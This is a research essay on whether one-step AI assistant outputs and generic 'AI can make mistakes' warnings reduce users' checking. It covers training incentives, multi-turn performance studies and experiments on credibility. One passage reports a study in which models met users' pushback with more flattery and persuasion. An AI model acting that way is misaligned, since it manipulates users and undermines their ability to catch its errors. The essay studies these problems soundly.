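# How one-step AI products and error warnings affect whether users check outputs

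## The argument that one-step AI products discourage checking

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude take a request in everyday language and return text, images, documents or working programs. They usually display a short notice near the answer saying that AI can make mistakes. Some design researchers argue that a finished answer gives people little reason or opportunity to check it, and that the notice does not make up for this.

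A holiday plan illustrates the argument. Suppose a woman types "Plan five days in Lisbon for two adults and a six-year-old, no car, moderate budget." Within a minute she has a day-by-day itinerary with museums and their opening hours, train times, restaurants and estimated daily costs. She has answered no questions about what the child enjoys and seen no list of possible sights or rough outline that she could have changed. A warning appears in small type under the itinerary. Nielsen Norman Group's *AI Chatbots Discourage Error Checking* gives the typical wording as "XYZ bot can make mistakes, please check responses". The wording is the same whether all the opening hours are right or half of them are wrong. On the International Energy Agency's website, the chatbot's reminder scrolls out of view soon after a conversation begins.

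One-step delivery is a product default in which one request produces a complete output, with no question, plan or draft stage in between. The output may be a chat reply or an artifact, something self-contained such as a document, program or interactive tool. Some people call this one-shot design, which is easily confused with one-shot prompting, a machine-learning term for including a single worked example in the request. For example, a user who pastes in last year's itinerary as a model for this year's is doing one-shot prompting, whether the product works in one step or several.

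One-step output is only the default, and most assistants will work in stages if a user insists. Someone planning a trip to Lisbon can ask for a list of neighborhoods, pick one, and then ask for a plan for a single morning. But Nielsen Norman Group points out that people can work through a document part by part only if they already know what the parts should be, and a first-time visitor may not know that about an itinerary.

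### Four claims and who makes them

The criticism contains four claims, and each could be true while another is false:

1. AI products deliver one finished output by default.
2. People check that output less than they would check the same work if it came in stages.
3. A general warning, meaning a fixed notice that AI may err which does not say where, fails to bring the checking back.
4. A different design would bring it back.

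Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that researches and advises on user experience, makes all four points in one short article, though it treats asking for a whole document as more the user's choice than something the product imposes. The article's newest references date from April 2025, so it describes products of about that time. It is a practitioners' essay and doesn't measure whether users check outputs. Its evidence is cases of lawyers who cited court decisions that do not exist and applicants for the firm's own internships whose cover letters ended with "Let me know if you need anything else!"

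Academic researchers in human-computer interaction have made the claims separately. On the default, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) write in *Drag or Traction* that companies optimize generative AI tools for "seamlessness", so that the output looks like a product to consume rather than material to work on. However, they studied six designers looking for ideas, and worried that a designer would settle too early on the machine's first suggestion, which need not be wrong. Their description of the tools fits the marketing in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 launch page for its newest models, which promises "professional outputs that match industry standards". The page promises finished work but doesn't specify how many steps the user takes to get it.

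The claim that one-step products reduce checking rests mostly on an argument about effort. To check the Lisbon plan, the woman has to read all of it, pick out the statements that could be wrong, look each one up, and see whether the schedule works given the facts (the plan may have her arriving at a museum at half past four when it closes at five). If she finds a mistake, she has to describe it to the assistant and then also read the new version, because the revision may have introduced other mistakes. She would have done much of this along the way if she had built the plan herself. Nielsen Norman Group takes this point from David Woods, a safety systems researcher, who observed in 1985 that people find it far harder to analyze a whole when they have not worked on its parts.

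Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues (2024), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, add a psychological reason: long outputs take more effort to evaluate, and how quickly they appear may make users overconfident. They infer this from older experiments on reasoning, memory and web search, and call for tests on people using generative AI. Microsoft (2024), in a synthesis of research on reliance, includes travel itineraries among the outputs that take more effort to evaluate.

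None of this yet shows that one-step products make people check less, since people might rarely check one-step outputs because they rarely check most things. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, cite research finding that people in ordinary cooperative conversation seldom stop to judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. Their review concerns assistants that organizations offer to customers, patients, students and employees. In their view, the field does not yet have the evidence to determine whether such assistants lower scrutiny compared with a conventional search or with whatever people would otherwise have used. A critic of one-step delivery would need a more specific comparison between two versions of the same assistant, one that delivers everything at once and one that does not.

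Nielsen Norman Group objects that the small warning label is the only thing in a chat window that acknowledges possible error, while the suggested next questions encourage the user to move on. This objection is consistent with experimental evidence from Blanchard and colleagues, who found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

Some proposals for a better design rely on targeted cues, which are signals tied to a particular answer or passage. Nielsen Norman Group recommends that a citation open at the exact passage it refers to, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* calls for tools that help users find the parts of a text that need fact-checking. Other proposals require the user to do something before receiving or using the output, which researchers often call friction. *Probing How Users Interact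 with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists several examples, including an interface that cuts AI-written code into scrambled blocks and makes the user put them in order before running the program.

Nielsen Norman Group suggests that chatbots offer ready-made follow-up questions such as "How certain are you of this answer?" This looks doubtful because it sends the user back to the source of the possible error. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in AI output. The more they pushed back, the more the model produced flattery and other forms of persuasion.

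### Doubting, checking, finding the error and acting on the answer

"Checking" covers several things that people can do separately. Blanchard and colleagues define skepticism as recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source or test, which a person can attempt without finding the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect what one decides or does.

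Suppose the Lisbon itinerary includes a Sunday day trip and gives the last train back as 22:40, but no such train runs on Sundays. The 22:40 is a hallucination, meaning plausible generated content that is false or that its source does not support. The woman is skeptical because the time sounds late. She attempts verification by looking up the railway's timetable, but she opens the weekday version, which does show a train at 22:40. Reassured, she relies on the answer and books a table for eight o'clock, and she will miss the last train. Her husband, who distrusts chatbots, might have thrown the whole itinerary away without looking anything up. That would be skepticism without verification or reliance, and he would lose the parts of the plan that were right.

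Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, in which 77 people used an AI assistant to solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. The researchers had inserted plausible misinformation into the assistant's answers. The participants who relied most heavily on the assistant often copied whole paragraphs, and some accepted false information even after hesitating over it.

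The distinction affects how far readers can trust the research. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classified, all examined reliance, six examined verification and only two examined skepticism. If people change their final answers after a warning, that does not show that the warning made them doubt and then check, because researchers often measured neither. An unchanged final answer also does not show that the warning had no effect, because the woman with the wrong timetable would look the same in the results as someone who never had a doubt.

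Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, which is how *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) uses the word. Underreliance is rejecting an output that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Some researchers define overreliance more broadly. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), it means depending on AI more than its accuracy warrants, and it includes reduced verification. The narrower definition is more useful here because it lets us ask whether failing to check leads to overreliance, while the broader one already counts failing to check as part of overreliance.

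All three terms are necessary, as an example shows. Suppose the itinerary contains ten facts, eight right and two wrong. A traveler who accepts all ten overrelies twice. One who rejects all ten never overrelies, but he also rejects eight correct facts. If an experiment counted only overreliance, he would get the best score, and any warning that scared people away from the assistant would also score well. Appropriate reliance requires accepting the eight correct facts and rejecting the two wrong ones. Even appropriate reliance does not prove that anyone checked, because if all ten facts had been right, the traveler who accepts everything would have relied appropriately by luck.

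### Errors in late 2026

Checking matters because even the best models of late 2026, which are much more capable than those in most of the published experiments, still produce false statements and incomplete work. If AI assistants were almost never wrong, skipping the checks would simply save users time.

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026), the company reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the highest effort setting. The rate can vary widely between models. In September, the company had reported 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

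The 59% hallucination rate is the share of questions the model didn't get right on which it gave a false answer instead of declining. It leaves out the questions the model answered correctly, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. If a model with this rate answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it would give false answers to about 24 of the other 40 and decline the remaining 16. If it answered 90 correctly, it would give about six false answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists accuracy and hallucination rate as separate components, and a model can score high on both. GPT-6.2 Astra did, with accuracy second only to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Everyday requests also differ from test questions, so neither figure predicts how many errors a Lisbon itinerary will contain. But a model with a high hallucination rate often answers when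 it doesn't know, so a user may get a wrong opening time that she would have looked up if the model had admitted it didn't know.

Finished work can also fall short without containing a false statement. Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including newer versions of both, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is one organization's demanding standard, but the tasks are close to what OpenAI advertises when it promises professional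 outputs.

Work that scores 65% may have lost marks for omissions as well as false statements, and omissions are hard to catch by checking what is on the page. On one test in its coding index, Artificial Analysis found GPT-6.2 Sol more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts. The traveler could check every train time in her itinerary and still not learn that a museum admits only people who booked a week ahead, if the itinerary leaves that out.

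## Why AI assistants answer in one step

AI assistants answer in one step partly because of how developers train the models and partly because of how companies design the products. The evidence on training is better, although much of it comes from small models or models that companies have since replaced.

### Training that scores one reply at a time

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then tune it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores reflect which replies people prefer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *COLLABLLM* that such scoring mostly covers a single reply, which leads models to answer when they should ask the user a question.

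An AI assistant could give a woman planning five days in Lisbon a full itinerary, or it could first ask whether her six-year-old can manage steep hills on foot. Someone who has to score only that reply will probably prefer the itinerary, because the question contains no plan. The question helps only two or three messages later, after the scoring is over, when it leads to a plan without a long climb.

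Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated user who wanted a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote the whole function immediately but added unrequested steps, such as converting everything to lowercase and deleting common words. CollabLLM, the model the researchers had trained, first asked what kind of splitting the user wanted. The researchers scored both replies in several ways. A language model judging helpfulness scored the finished function higher, even though it was wrong. Both replies got zero on a test of correctness, since one was wrong and the other had not answered yet. Training a model on either score would therefore not teach it to ask first.

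CollabLLM's training instead scores a reply by how the rest of the conversation turns out:

1. The model writes a reply, which can be an answer or a question.
2. A second language model plays the user, with a goal that the first model cannot see, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns.
3. A scoring function rates the whole conversation.
4. The average rating over the possible continuations becomes the score of the original reply.

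In slightly simplified notation, the researchers' "multiturn-aware reward" is:

> MR(m | h, g) = E[ R(h + m + f | g) ], with f drawn from P(f | h, m)

Here m is the reply, h is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, and g is the user's goal. A possible future, f, is the messages after the reply. P(f | h, m) is the probability of that future given the conversation and the reply, and the simulated user approximates this probability. R is the rating of the complete conversation, and E is the average over futures.

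The rating has three parts:

> R(c | g) ≈ S(a, y) − min(λT, 1) + J

Here, c is the complete conversation, a is the final answer taken from it, y is a reference answer for the goal g, and S measures how well a matches y. T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the conversation, and λ sets the length penalty, which cannot exceed 1. J is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as how engaging the conversation was. The length penalty discourages pointless questions, because each question adds text for the user to read and answer.

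Suppose the instant Lisbon itinerary leads to three simulated conversations rated 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, an average of 0.5, because the simulated user often wants something else. The question about hills leads to conversations rated 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, an average of about 0.77. Training on these scores makes the assistant more likely to ask the question next time, although the question contained no plan. Simulating conversations to the end would take too much computation, so the researchers looked only a few turns ahead and found that two turns gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

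In simulated conversations, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, solved 13% of coding problems with the method, compared with 11% when it was instructed to ask questions. On hard math problems, its success rate was 16.5% with the method and 12.5% with the instruction. These gains are proportionally sizable, but the model still failed most of the problems.

The researchers also ran a study with 201 people recruited online, who each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Whether questions saved time depended on which ones the assistant asked. People using CollabLLM took 15.6% less time than those using a model that had merely been told to ask questions, which one participant complained "asked me the same questions over and over".

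However, the study required every participant to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so nobody could take a finished document after one request, as one-step delivery allows. The study therefore compares better and worse long conversations. It measured ratings and time, neither of which shows whether people caught errors.

CollabLLM also asked for clarification when it didn't need to. On a set of ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones and 28% of the clear ones. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, did so on 15% and 4%, respectively. A company that adopted CollabLLM's training would annoy some users whose questions were already clear.

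### Poor revision and poor conversation

Training models on single answers can also make them worse at revising those answers. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on math problems, rewarding it for a correct answer on a single attempt. They then asked it to try again after each wrong answer. When the model failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70% of cases.

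According to Liu and colleagues, this training concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers. The chance that two independent attempts match is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. If a model gives ten answers a probability of 10% each, two attempts match 10% of the time. If it gives one answer 90%, they match at least 81% of the time. This concentration helps when the favored answer is right, but otherwise the model repeats its mistake unless it has learned to use feedback. Liu and colleagues found the same narrowing in models that others had trained. In one about ten times larger than theirs, the share of distinct answers fell from 78% to 66%. When they included the "try again" messages in training, success over several turns improved by up to 14%.

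A traveler who doubts a train time might run into the same problem. If she says only that the time looks wrong and the assistant repeats it, she may conclude that it was right. But itineraries are very different from math problems, and she could give the assistant more information by pasting in the timetable.

In *MT-PINGEVAL*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether language models can benefit from conversation. They had models play two-player games in which each player sees something that the other cannot. In one game, a describer sees a photograph and a guesser has to pick it out of six. In another, each player has a position from the same game of chess, and together they must decide which came first. Each player could use 128 tokens in a game of 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. In principle, more turns can't make players do worse, because they can split a one-turn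 message across several turns. Players can do much better if they use the extra turns to ask about whatever is still unclear.

The models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Qwen-VL8B and Gemma3-12B. Extra turns usually didn't improve their results, and made every model worse in the two games about identifying images. The main problem in those games was that models stopped too early. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had 16 turns to identify a photograph, it used fewer than four on average, although the instructions encouraged players to keep talking until they were sure.

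There were exceptions. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on questions about a pair of pictures rose from 53.2% to 59.3% as the number of turns grew from 2 to 16. With extended reasoning, its score started higher and fell slightly. All the models got better at finding the one person who appeared in both players' lists, but mostly because each turn allowed another guess. With 16 turns, a program that guessed at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning.

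People who played a version of the photograph game succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, with the two players using about 60 words in total. The comparison is rough because they had more photographs to choose from but no limit on turns. Eisenstein and colleagues also found similar trends in newer Gemini Flash models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, though that model improved at chess when extra turns also gave it more words.

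These results suggest a possible reason why AI products answer in one step. If models gain little from conversation, companies have little reason to build products that depend on it, and developers then have less reason to train models for it.

### What the product adds

Most assistants give the user a single text box. *Proof-First UX Framework*, a UXPA Magazine essay about AI video tools by the designer Bhakti Bathia, describes the resulting pattern as prompt, output, prompt, output. Someone who asks for a short clip about a bakery lets the software choose the pacing, camera angles, lighting and music, and sees those choices only in the finished video. If she dislikes the result, she has to guess which words to change. Bathia thinks many companies design for "wow moments", such as the instant reveal of a finished clip.

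OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for ChatGPT show some of the company's aims. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses, and it made another small cut in February. It described such changes as part of continuing experiments to balance answer quality and speed. Users can still select longer thinking. In March, the company promoted GPT-5.3 Instant as having fewer unnecessary caveats, in response to user feedback about tone, relevance and flow. It also promoted GPT-5.4 as doing what people ask "with less back and forth".

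Users reasonably want speed and flow, and they can judge both immediately, but they often can't judge accuracy until much later. The Lisbon traveler can rate her itinerary as soon as it appears, weeks before she finds out about the Sunday train. A company that tunes its product on early reactions will therefore count a question that delays the itinerary against the product, but may never count a wrong train time.

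Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, recorded what six products did when asked to make a website. One of the researchers spent a week trying them with ordinary descriptions and no code:

| Product | Before the website | After the website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Canvas | Nothing | One-line overview |
| Gemini Canvas | One-line plan | One-line overview |
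| Claude Artifacts | One-line plan | Longer description |
| Lovable | Longer plan | Longer description |
| v0 | Nothing | Longer description |
| Replit | Longer plan, and a request for details if the prompt was too short | Longer description |

Only Replit asked for anything before building, and only when the user had written very little. Users could read the other plans but had no decisions to make. The walkthrough was small and covered one kind of task, and the products change quickly. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI removed canvas from its GPT-5.5 models and moved writing and coding into the ordinary chat.

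Some products do pause for the user's approval. Bathia found that HeyGen, a video generator, shows a storyboard in its chat editor before the user confirms the video. She points out that this kind of preview saves people from spending time and credits on a video they don't want. That may be why the practice has caught on in video generation, while users can regenerate a travel itinerary with almost no time or expense.

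### What OpenAI tells its models about questions

OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to ask clarifying questions in some cases rather than always answer at once. *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI's summary of the first version, lists "ask clarifying questions when necessary" as a default behavior. For the second version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists an instruction to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

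The second instruction is a guideline, the weakest level of instruction in the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. A model may set a guideline aside because of context, even if the user never mentions the guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate cancels the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, a model might take a brisk request for an itinerary to mean that the user wants no questions.

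The October version treats misunderstanding as a safety risk, since an assistant told to "clean up my desktop" might delete all the files. OpenAI wants models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user meant, and to ask "as appropriate". When to ask is left to the model's judgment, which depends on training, and the company acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully follow the document. If training rewards immediate answers, a weak instruction to ask questions may have little effect.

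Stating assumptions is a useful compromise. The assistant could deliver the itinerary at once and add that it has assumed a Thursday arrival and a child who can walk three miles a day. The traveler would lose no time, and she could correct either assumption if it was wrong. She would still have to check the opening hours, because a list of assumptions about her trip would not reveal a factual error.

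### The case for answering at once

Many requests need no clarification. Someone who asks what 50 dollars is in euros, or asks for a paragraph in Portuguese, would find a follow-up question irritating. Even when a request is vague, people may not know what they want until they see an attempt. The Lisbon traveler, for example, may discover that she minds hills only when she reads a plan full of them. Bathia concedes that users dislike extra steps, and that it is debatable whether they would rather edit a plan or react to a first draft.

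Models also tend to do worse when a task arrives in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into parts. One was a word problem about a boy who wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready, and later messages supply the other facts. A language model played the user and revealed at most one part per message.

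The researchers ran more than 200,000 such conversations with 15 models. Performance fell by 39% on average across six kinds of task. GPT-4.1, for example, dropped from 96.6 to 72.6 on coding and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. When the researchers listed all the parts in one message, models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main problem. The models mainly became less reliable. Their best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled.

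The results from Laban and colleagues support asking users for everything up front, but they also count against the habit of answering in one step. Conversations went badly partly because models offered complete solutions too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own earlier answers after the user had supplied the missing facts.

Newer models still have the problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. The study also replaced each model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged" and had the model generate its last reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this fixed half of the failed conversations but made 15%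 of the successful ones fail. The models' earlier replies had often led to errors, but were sometimes necessary for a correct result.

Other recent tests also suggest that models do worse in multi-turn conversations. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question and 59.0 on the first follow-up. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports lower performance on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model can search documents. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. The *ToolTurns* figures are hard to interpret because the grading model had no access to evidence the agent had gathered for earlier requests.

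*Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) recovers much of it by rewriting the user's input, and criticizes Laban and colleagues for simulating passive users who don't correct a model's wrong assumptions. A real traveler arriving on Thursday would object if she read that the plan assumed a Saturday arrival. Laban and colleagues think their simulation is more likely to understate the problem, because their simulated users always supplied all the necessary information eventually and real people may not. Both points are plausible, so the loss in real conversations could be larger or smaller than in the simulation.

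These experiments also have a more basic limit as evidence for one-step delivery. They compare a complete request in one message with the same information spread over several messages. They don't cover a person who sends a vague request and accepts the first answer, because the model then never receives some of the information.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, tested that situation with writing tasks that professionals in 25 fields had designed. They hid the procedure and the required format from the model, then measured what share of checklist items the finished text satisfied. When GPT-4o wrote immediately, it satisfied 46% in social science, 41% in technology and 40% in the humanities. When it could first ask a simulated user up to five questions, it satisfied 56%, 50% and 57%. When a small model trained to ask for missing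 information asked the questions instead, and GPT-4o still did the writing, the figures rose to 83%, 53% and 71%.

The researchers designed these tasks to require questions, and the simulated user already had the hidden information. The gains would be smaller for requests that were nearly complete. Still, these results and those of Laban and colleagues suggest that an assistant should answer at once when the request contains what the task needs, and ask early when it does not. An assistant that treats both kinds of request the same way will get many of the vague ones wrong.

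### Agents that work for hours

Some major AI products can now show a plan or take new directions before they finish their output. Since March 2026, OpenAI has offered a version of ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that can show a plan at the start and lets the user redirect it while it works. The company also says people can steer its coding agent, GPT-5.3-Codex, during a task, and it sells models for long-running programming projects.

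But users can ignore these plans. OpenAI presents the GPT-5.4 plan as a way to get a better result "without additional turns", so the work continues whether or not anyone reads it. An agent may take hundreds of steps to build a program without the user taking part in any of them. If Woods was right that people struggle to analyze a whole when they have not worked on its parts, a program that took an agent three hours will be harder to check than a chat reply, even if the agent built it in many stages.

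OpenAI's rules for agents deal mainly with permission. In September 2025, the company added a principle that an agent should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, including the permitted actions, subgoals and costs. This agreement can be implicit, and it covers what the agent may do rather than whether its output is correct, so a user could approve every action in the plan for a Lisbon trip and still receive the wrong train time.

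In most of the products described here, one request still leads to a finished output if the user does nothing more, so the first claim is true in that sense. It is false if it means that users can't step in. How much this affects checking depends on whether they do, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include figures on how many users read or change the plan.

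## How a finished output changes the decision to check

Even when a product lets users step in, they have to decide whether checking is worth the trouble. In a simple model, meant as an illustration and not as a description of how people actually think, checking pays when

> p × d × L > c

Here p is the user's perceived chance of an error, d is the chance that checking would find the error, L is the loss if the error stands, and c is the time and effort checking takes.

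The Lisbon itinerary lists the last train back from the Sunday day trip at 22:40. Suppose the traveler thinks there is a 10% chance that this time is wrong. Looking it up would reveal an error only 80% of the time, because she might open the weekday timetable by mistake. Missing the train would cost her $150 for a taxi, and she values the few minutes of checking at $3. The expected saving from checking is 0.10 × 0.80 × $150 = $12, which is more than the $3 her time is worth, so checking is worthwhile.

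Changes in presentation can tip this decision either way. The figures in this table are invented:

| What the traveler sees | p | d | L | c | p × d × L | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rough list of trains | 10% | 80% | $150 | $3 | $12.00 | Yes |
| A polished itinerary | 2% | 80% | $150 | $3 | $2.40 | No |
| A polished itinerary with a general warning | 3% | 80% | $150 | $3 | $3.60 | Barely |
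| A polished itinerary with a link to the Sunday timetable | 2% | 95% | $150 | $0.50 | $2.85 | Yes |

A polished itinerary looks like the work of someone who knows the trains, so the traveler thinks an error is less likely. The warning raises her estimate slightly, which is just enough in this case to make checking worthwhile. But it raises the estimate for every statement in the itinerary, so it doesn't help her choose which ones to check, and looking up all 30 facts at $3 each would cost her $90. The warning also doesn't change the harm an error would cause or the cost of checking. With a link to the timetable, she trusts the itinerary as much as before, but she can check it in seconds and is unlikely to open the wrong timetable.

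### When not checking is reasonable

If the itinerary recommends a café that turns out to be closed, the traveler walks to the next one. With a loss of $5 and a 10% chance of error, the check is worth 40 cents but costs $3, so she should skip it.

Skipping a check can be reasonable even when the stakes are high. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Microsoft's research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, includes a borrowed example in which a person is right 60% of the time at a task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, she should go with the AI, which is still the right choice if the AI turns out to have made one of its rare mistakes. So missing an error doesn't prove that someone was careless.

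A user can make the wrong choice about checking when p is far from the true chance of error. If the traveler believes the chance is 2% and it is actually 10%, she skips a check worth $12 to save $3. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a formal model of the time that AI saves, treats checking as a choice of how many minutes to spend. A worker who underestimates the error rate spends fewer minutes, and none at all if her estimate falls below the point where checking becomes worthwhile. In the train example, that point is 2.5%.

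The model also predicts that a more accurate AI may not reduce the number of errors that get through, even if workers know exactly how accurate it is. Suppose each minute of checking catches a fifth of the remaining errors. A worker checks until too few errors remain to justify another minute, so a more accurate AI saves her time but leaves about as many errors in the finished work. Making outputs easier to verify, for example by including sources or tests, should reduce both the checking time and the errors left. These two predictions are still theoretical, because the paper tests only other predictions of the model, and tests those on AI reviewers.

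Users have little information for estimating p. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that they may know a system's benchmark scores or have heard anecdotes, but can't see how reliable it is on their particular question. Publicity may lower their estimates further. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns that optimistic messages about benchmarks can lead people to check an AI agent less or stop checking it.

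People learn from mistakes they notice. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people use an AI to generate diagrams and set its error rate at 10%, 30% or 50%. Those who saw more errors used it less. The researchers controlled the errors, so the effect is causal. But a faulty diagram is probably easier to notice than a wrong train time, and the traveler won't learn from errors she doesn't notice.

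Checking is also harder for some people than for others. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists conditions that make it harder in poorer regions, including unreliable connections, expensive mobile data, few local reference sources and paywalled journals. Someone in that position may check less than the Lisbon traveler despite worrying more about errors.

### Fluent text

Psychologists have found that people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) cites experiments on this effect going back to 1977. Speed may have a similar influence. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe research in which people judged answers to problems as more correct when the answers appeared sooner. Passi and colleagues conclude that users of generative AI often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy, but the study they cite dates from 2010, before today's assistants existed.

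A polished paper is weaker evidence of careful work than it used to be. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewers could once tell from a rough draft how much effort had gone into a paper, but AI now gives weak studies the same clean figures and tidy references as good ones. Making text more readable can also make it less accurate. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites a study of AI summaries of scientific papers that were clear but overgeneralized the papers' claims.

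Recent experiments confirm that people have trouble telling accurate from inaccurate AI text when it is fluent. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, 81 participants gave fluent hallucinations an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78 when they had no other signals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of correct chatbot answers at 3.78 and incorrect ones at 3.63, a small but statistically significant difference.

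Neither result shows that fluency was the reason. The participants may not have known the facts, in which case they would have struggled with clumsy text too. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to show people the same false answer in both smooth and awkward wording.

Some kinds of polish may help users notice errors. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business users reviewed data analyses by an AI. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price within a range but tested only one price. When the response laid out the AI's steps in a clear format, eight of nine people noticed the flaw, compared with five of ten in a preliminary study without the formatting. The groups were tiny, the comparison is between two separate studies, and formatting made a substantial difference for only this flaw. When the formatted response also listed alternative methods, only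 four of nine people noticed the flaw. Still, a layout that shows the steps could raise d even as its neatness lowers p.

### Conversation

An answer may also seem more believable because it arrives in a conversation. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, ran two experiments with 1,222 people in total. They randomly assigned each person to one of three formats: a video of a chatbot typing its answers, a voice assistant speaking them, or a static encyclopedia page. The content was identical across formats, and half the answers contained errors. For example, one correctly advised making loud noises if you meet a wolf, but wrongly said this would keep the wolf from noticing you.

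People found the conversational answers more credible than the encyclopedia page, mostly when the answers contained errors. In both experiments, participants were worse at telling accurate from inaccurate information when they heard it from a voice assistant than when they read it on the encyclopedia page. For the text chatbot, this difference was statistically significant only in the second experiment. Branding the formats as ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia made no difference.

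The format caused these effects, but the reason is less clear. Ease of reading can't explain the chatbot's advantage, because participants found the chatbot's text and the encyclopedia page about equally easy to understand. They felt more as if they were dealing with an intelligent being when they watched the chatbot (3.72 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.49 for the encyclopedia in the first experiment). People who felt this more strongly also gave higher credibility ratings, but Anderl and colleagues did not vary the feeling separately, so they can't say that it caused the ratings.

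Participants also said that, in general, they trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants. Yet they then rated the specific claims as more credible when those claims came from a chatbot or voice assistant.

The experiments measured belief and provide almost no evidence about whether people verify what they read. In the first, 44 of 600 people admitted to looking up facts during the study, and the number did not differ significantly between formats. Participants also only watched someone else's exchange with the chatbot. Anderl and colleagues think the effect would be stronger in a real conversation, but they did not test this.

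*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) found a similar pattern for health claims. The study randomly assigned 405 people to read the same four Polish texts as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts. Belief in false claims (for example, that most people with high blood pressure need no medication) averaged 2.17 on a five-point scale for articles and 2.56 for ChatGPT replies. True claims got about the same ratings in every format. Frequent users of language models were no more or less inclined to believe the ChatGPT versions.

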